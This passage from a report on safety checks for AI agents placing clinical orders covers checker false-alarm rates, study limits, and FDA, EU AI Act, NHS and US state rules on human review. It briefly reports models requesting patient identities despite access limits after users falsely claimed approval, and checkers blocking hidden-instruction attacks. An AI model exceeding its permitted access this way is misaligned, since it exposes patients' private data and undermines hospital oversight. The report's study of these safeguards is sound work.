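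s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

Ghafouri's best judge caught 85% of faulty runs and flagged just under 3% of correct ones. If 1% of runs are faulty, 10,000 runs contain 100 faulty ones. The judge would flag about 85 of these and about 255 correct runs, so only 25% of its warnings would be justified. If 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of its warnings would be justified. As an agent improves, a larger share of a check's warnings are therefore false, even if the check stays the same. This may partly explain why only 11% of the rules' blocks were justified for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most accurate agent in the Charité study.

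During development, Charité's AI checker blocked 15% to 20% of the correct sequences, of which there were only 20. This is the closest Charité figure to Ghafouri's 6%.

The low rates in *Accessed, never disclosed* are a best case. The gates received the same criterion that the researchers used to label the requests, and a fixed rule given the type of task made no mistakes. Deciding whether a task needs a patient's name is also much easier than deciding whether a dose is right. Ghafouri's rule-based checker has no meaningful false-alarm rate, because only runs that passed it could count as correct.

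Wu and colleagues point out that an earlier system intercepted all 162 staged attacks on a group of AI agents, but the test included no harmless cases, so it couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly block them. The prototype gateway for medical devices also rejected every faulty proposal, but in only a few scripted tests.

### Patients, staff and deliberate deception

None of these experiments measured harm to patients. "High-severity" in the Charité study means an error could have had immediate consequences, but a radiologist might have noticed a wrong entry before anyone acted on it. Ghafouri assigned levels of harm by rule, and no clinician reviewed them. The researchers also chose how many misleading documents or faults to include, so their error rates can't predict how often an agent would make errors in a real hospital.

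The effect on staff is just as uncertain. The agents handled the blocks themselves, so the experiments can't show how long a pharmacist would take to resolve one, or whether pharmacists would start clicking through them as clinicians do with drug alerts.

The tests only partly cover deliberate deception. Eminovic and colleagues left hidden instructions out of their main study. During development, their checker stopped 24 of 25 scripted attacks that used such instructions, but they had also refined the checker on development scenarios. When users in *Accessed, never disclosed* falsely claimed that the hospital had approved the workflow, three of the five models requested patients' identities in 43% to 76% of cases despite instructions limiting such access, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% after a plain request. None of the experiments studied an agent itself trying to get a wrong order past a check.

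No published trial appears to have tested an automated check that can block an AI agent's orders in live care. Utah's Doctronic pilot runs automatic checks on real prescriptions, but its published results don't show how many errors each check stopped. The closest trial is Agweyu and colleagues' randomised trial in Kenya, where an AI tool checked clinicians' decisions and the clinicians could ignore it. Experts judged 4.2% of the 1,000 red-alert outputs they reviewed to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial found no evidence that the tool changed how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or prescribed malaria drugs incorrectly.

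The planned ClinGuard trial at Duke could provide some of this evidence during its shadow mode, before the gate blocks anything. If clinicians reviewed a random sample of both the proposals the gate would approve and those it would block, the hospital could estimate how many errors the gate misses and how many good orders it would stop. To learn how blocks affect patients and staff, the hospital would then have to switch the gate on in some wards and compare them with others.

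## What laws and safety frameworks require

None of the main American, European or English frameworks requires a hospital to run all the checks that stopped the morphine prescription. Some frameworks apply to the company that sells the software and others to the hospital that uses it. A few US state laws apply to individual clinicians or insurers. A vendor's duties often depend on whether its software counts as a medical device.

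### When clinical software is a medical device in the United States

In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Software stays outside device regulation if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or patterns and signals from sensors.
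2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets those professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of the four criteria is still legal, but it is a medical device, so the FDA can demand evidence that it is safe and effective. The criteria are binding because Congress wrote them into law, but the guidance is not.

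The first criterion can depend on how often someone takes a measurement. The FDA (2026) treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between the two. In its examples, software that suggests intravenous fluids based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests can stay outside device regulation, while software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of blood tests over 24 hours can't. A morphine tool that reads one kidney result a day looks more like the fluids example. It would be a device if it also analysed continuous readings from a breathing monitor.

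Software that advises patients instead of professionals also counts as a device, although the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules for some of these products. The law firm Covington points out that the guidance doesn't cover how the agency would treat AI-generated prescription renewals, such as those in Utah's pilots, or how medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

### What the clinician must be able to review

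The fourth criterion is the closest to the checks on the morphine draft. For software to meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients. It should also list the medical information the software needs, explain how to obtain it, and specify the quality required. It should describe in plain language how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies.

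For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values. Clinicians should have access to the sources, such as a guideline with its date or version. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, software uses the daily step counts of a patient with lung disease, gives the date of the measurement, and warns about days without data.

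A morphine tool that followed this advice would show the kidney result it used and name version 1 of the pain guideline. The doctor would then have a reasonable chance of noticing that the result was from yesterday. But the tool might not warn the doctor, because yesterday's result is neither missing nor corrupted. The FDA also recommends that the inputs not omit material information, which arguably covers today's result. It doesn't recommend searching the record again before the doctor signs, or checking whether the publisher has replaced the guideline.

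In two other examples, software fails this criterion. One product suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is a device because the clinician can't see which inputs it considered, which variables mattered most, or whether the developer tested it on separate data. The other product ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, but it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

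This is a lot of information for one screen, so under the 2026 guidance, developers should put the details that matter most for the decision first and make the rest available on request. A bigger weakness is that software can meet the criterion even if clinicians never use the information. In Festor and colleagues' study, physicians didn't look more at the patient's chart when the AI's advice was unsafe.

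### Why urgent decisions are treated differently

The FDA believes software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice and because automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that detects sepsis or a stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may be exempt from the device rules, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours isn't.

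If clinicians can't act as an effective check, it makes sense for someone else to examine the software before they use it. But Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The 2022 version of the guidance put the time-critical limit under the third criterion, and critics objected that the law contained no such condition. The FDA has since moved the limit to the fourth criterion, but its overall approach hasn't changed.

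A recommendation to give naloxone to someone who has stopped breathing is clearly time-critical. The morphine prescription probably isn't, since the patient can wait for a doctor to read the chart. A doctor with 20 discharges to finish may have no more time to review the draft than one in an emergency. But the guidance is based on the software's intended use, so a heavy workload wouldn't make the software a device.

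### The dispute over single recommendations

Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options to meet the third criterion. The FDA treated a specific output, such as one drug, as a directive that could replace the clinician's judgement. In 2026 it kept this interpretation of the law but said it would use enforcement discretion, meaning it would not enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

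Supporters of the change argue that the old approach made software worse because, when a guideline named only one treatment, developers had to add alternatives that no good doctor would choose or submit the software for review as a device. Covington reports that many believed the FDA had read too much into the plural "recommendations" in the law and gone beyond what Congress intended. The senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee also criticized the 2022 guidance.

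The argument for the stricter approach is that a single answer encourages automation bias, because clinicians can accept it with one click instead of comparing the options on a list. Developers also have a commercial reason to decide that only one option is appropriate, and Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how they should judge this. The agency changed only its enforcement policy, so it could reverse the change without Congress, which leaves developers with some uncertainty.

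The evidence doesn't clearly favour lists. In Sivaraman and colleagues' trial, physicians did better with a simple recommendation than with less prescriptive advice. The missing definition is a more serious problem. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, but doctors can often choose from several reasonable antibiotics.

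The software may also lack facts that determine whether only one option is appropriate. A tool that has only yesterday's kidney result might present morphine as the obvious choice when today's result makes it a bad one. The relaxation seems reasonable when a current guideline names a single treatment and the software shows the passage, but it is harder to defend when the developer alone decides that there is no alternative.

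### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs this assessment under EU device law, so the morphine tool would probably be high-risk. A tool that only improves convenience or efficiency would not count as a safety component. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, including systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

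These duties don't apply yet. In July, the EU (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new date for AI medical devices is August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, according to the law firm Cooley. For the separately listed uses, it is December 2, 2027.

A system put on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the vendor of the morphine tool started selling it in 2027 and replaced the model in 2029, the replacement could bring the tool under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

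Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system performs. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. The vendor's overnight model change might be one, unless the vendor had planned for it. US manufacturers can similarly plan for changes with a predetermined change control plan.

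The Act doesn't list what a medical system's log must contain. It sets detailed minimum contents, including the time of each use and who verified the result, only for systems that identify people remotely by biometrics, such as their faces. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act requires users such as hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a patient complained about the morphine eight months later, the hospital might have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required it to be kept longer.

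The EU AI Act's *Article 13* also requires providers to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and oversight measures. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires hospitals to follow those instructions and assign oversight to competent people. A hospital that controls the input data must also make sure the data are relevant to the system's purpose. This rule might not exclude yesterday's kidney result, which is outdated but still relevant.

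The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since even the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial scored worse when they received wrong advice. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't require a second person to confirm a morphine dose, or even require anyone to approve each output individually.

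Further changes could weaken these duties for medical devices before they take effect. By August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equal protection. It can then limit overlapping duties, including logging, information for users and human oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

A separate proposal would go further by removing medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements by default, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Commission could later apply specific requirements to them. So far, the EU has made this change only for machinery, and Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the debate over medical devices to move to the revision of EU device law. According to a Council of the EU report, the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

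### England's clinical safety standards

England's clinical risk management standards already apply, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other care organisations that use them. Both apply whether or not the software is a medical device. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018.

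Both the manufacturer and the hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in managing clinical risk. This person oversees the safety work and approves its main documents. One of these is the hazard log, which lists each way the system could harm a patient, the possible causes, and the controls that reduce the risk. It also records how severe and how likely the harm is, before and after those controls. A safety case report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

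For the morphine tool, part of an invented hazard log might look like this.

| Hazard | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The draft recommends morphine despite a kidney injury | The AI read the record before today's result arrived | Repeat the search just before signing |
| The dose is too high for an older patient | Nobody replaced version 1 of the guideline | Compare the version with the publisher's |
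| An untested model writes the draft | The vendor changed the model overnight | Block drafts from unknown versions |

The main strength of this approach is that it can cover any failure, including those no regulator has thought of. It also makes a named clinician responsible and requires the hospital to do its own analysis instead of relying on the manufacturer's. But the log contains only the hazards someone identifies. If nobody at the hospital knows that the vendor can change the model without notice, the last row won't be there. Participants in focus groups NHS England held in 2025 said the standards need more work on AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after launch.

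NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but health and care bodies currently have a duty only to "have regard to" them. They must take the standards into account but could depart from them for good reason. Parliament has since strengthened the law. New or revised standards have been able to require compliance since July 2025, and to bind IT suppliers since February 2026.

NHS England consulted on revising both standards from June 29 to September 11, 2026. It plans to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach. Until it issues new versions, hospitals must apply the 2018 versions to AI agents that can place orders.

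### Guidance for American hospitals

The United States has no close equivalent to DCB0160. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

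The guidance covers clinical and administrative tools, so it would apply to a morphine-dosing tool. It encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product, validate it locally, and keep monitoring it after purchase. These steps would help a hospital discover that a new model calculates doses differently. But they concern the tool as a whole, and a hospital could follow them without checking whether one patient's kidney result is current. The guidance is also voluntary, though the Joint Commission could make parts of it a condition of accreditation.

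The US health department publishes the SAFER Guides, which are checklists for the safe use of electronic health records. The current edition, from January 2025, has eight guides on subjects such as ordering with decision support, following up test results, managing system changes and preparing for outages. They recommend many ordinary precautions that checks on AI recommendations depend on, such as coded allergy entries, tests of alerts after an upgrade, and clear responsibility for following up results.

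Medicare's rules for 2026 require hospitals in its programme promoting electronic records to confirm that they have assessed themselves against all eight guides, but the hospitals don't have to follow every recommendation. For example, a hospital could record that it never tests its alerts after an upgrade and still truthfully report that it completed the assessment.

### State laws on human review

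Several US states have passed laws that require a human to review or make certain decisions when AI is involved. These laws cover very different decisions, though they are often described together.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the human must do | Covers the morphine draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 (2025) | Practitioners' use of AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record | Review the records that the AI created | Yes |
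| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | Recommendations and treatment plans in psychotherapy | Review and approve them | No |
| California SB 1120 (2024) | Insurers' decisions to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity | Make the decision, as a licensed and competent professional | No |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | Insurers' denials on grounds of medical necessity | Review each denial with independent medical judgement | No |
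| California AB 3030 (2024) | AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters | Nothing, but a licensed provider's review removes the need for a disclaimer | No |

Texas law comes closest to requiring review of the morphine draft. Practitioners must review AI-created records in line with the state medical board's standards and tell patients about the use of AI. But the law doesn't require a second clinician or an independent calculation of the dose. A doctor who reads the draft and agrees with it has probably complied, even if the draft left out today's kidney result.

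The insurance laws are stricter, but they address the opposite risk, that a patient is denied treatment they need. If an insurer's AI in California classified the morphine as unnecessary, only a qualified professional could refuse it. The AI would also have to take into account the patient's own clinical history, and the insurer would have to review its clinical criteria at least once a year. These rules don't apply when a hospital's AI recommends morphine for a patient who shouldn't have it.

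Arizona's law comes closest of the five to requiring independent confirmation. It bars an insurer's medical director from denying a claim solely on someone else's recommendation, but it doesn't require the director to form a view before seeing that recommendation.

### How the frameworks compare

The table shows whether each framework calls for some version of the five checks. Most entries cover only part of a check, as the notes indicate. The FDA's entries are recommendations for software that a developer wants to keep outside device regulation. The EU's entries are duties that will apply to medical devices from August 2028 unless the law changes again.

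| Framework | Patient's record | Medical evidence | Model and configuration | Signer's authority | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Recommended (flag missing or corrupted data) | Recommended (dated sources) | Recommended (describe methods and testing) | Not addressed | Recommended (clinician can review the basis) |
| EU AI Act | Required (relevant input data) | Not addressed | Required (logs and instructions) | Required (for those overseeing the AI) | Required (ability to override) |
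| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Not addressed by name | Not addressed by name | Required (reassess risks after changes) | Not addressed by name | Not addressed by name |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Recommended (quality of a tool's data) | Not addressed | Recommended (local testing and monitoring) | Not addressed | Not addressed for individual cases |
| SAFER Guides | Recommended (coded entries, follow-up of results) | Recommended (review of decision support content) | Recommended (testing after changes) | Recommended (access by role) | Recommended (clinicians can override) |
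| Texas SB 1188 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Required (use within the practitioner's licence) | Required (review of AI-created records) |
| California SB 1120 | Required (patient's own history) | Required (yearly review of criteria) | Required (periodic review of performance) | Required (licensed professional) | Required (for denials, delays and changes) |

England's standards have few entries because they regulate a process. A hazard log could cover anywhere from none to all five of the checks, depending on how good it is.

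The most important gap is in the timing of checks. Several frameworks call for good data or dated sources, but none of them calls for a hospital to check again immediately before acting. The morphine tool could have satisfied the rules by using the best information available at 7:15, even though the laboratory posted the abnormal result at 7:30.

The rules also do little to ensure that the signer has the authority to sign. The EU's rule covers the people who oversee the AI, and Texas's covers the scope of the practitioner's licence. Neither requires software to check whether the doctor still works at the hospital. For controlled drugs, separate US signing rules require hospitals to withdraw a departed doctor's permission, but only once they learn of the departure.

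No framework in the table clearly requires the exact model version to accompany each recommendation. The EU's logs might contain it, but the Act doesn't explicitly require that for medical devices. In the United States, HTI-5 is about to remove the requirement that certified health records provide even a general description of predictive tools.

Most of these rules also assume that a clinician reads a recommendation and then decides. An AI agent that places orders directly doesn't meet the FDA's third criterion, so the software would probably count as a device. In the EU, people would have to be able to stop the agent, but the pharmacy may already have the prescription by the time someone does. Under England's standards, the clinical safety officer could address this in the hazard log by adding a control that holds high-risk orders until a person approves them.
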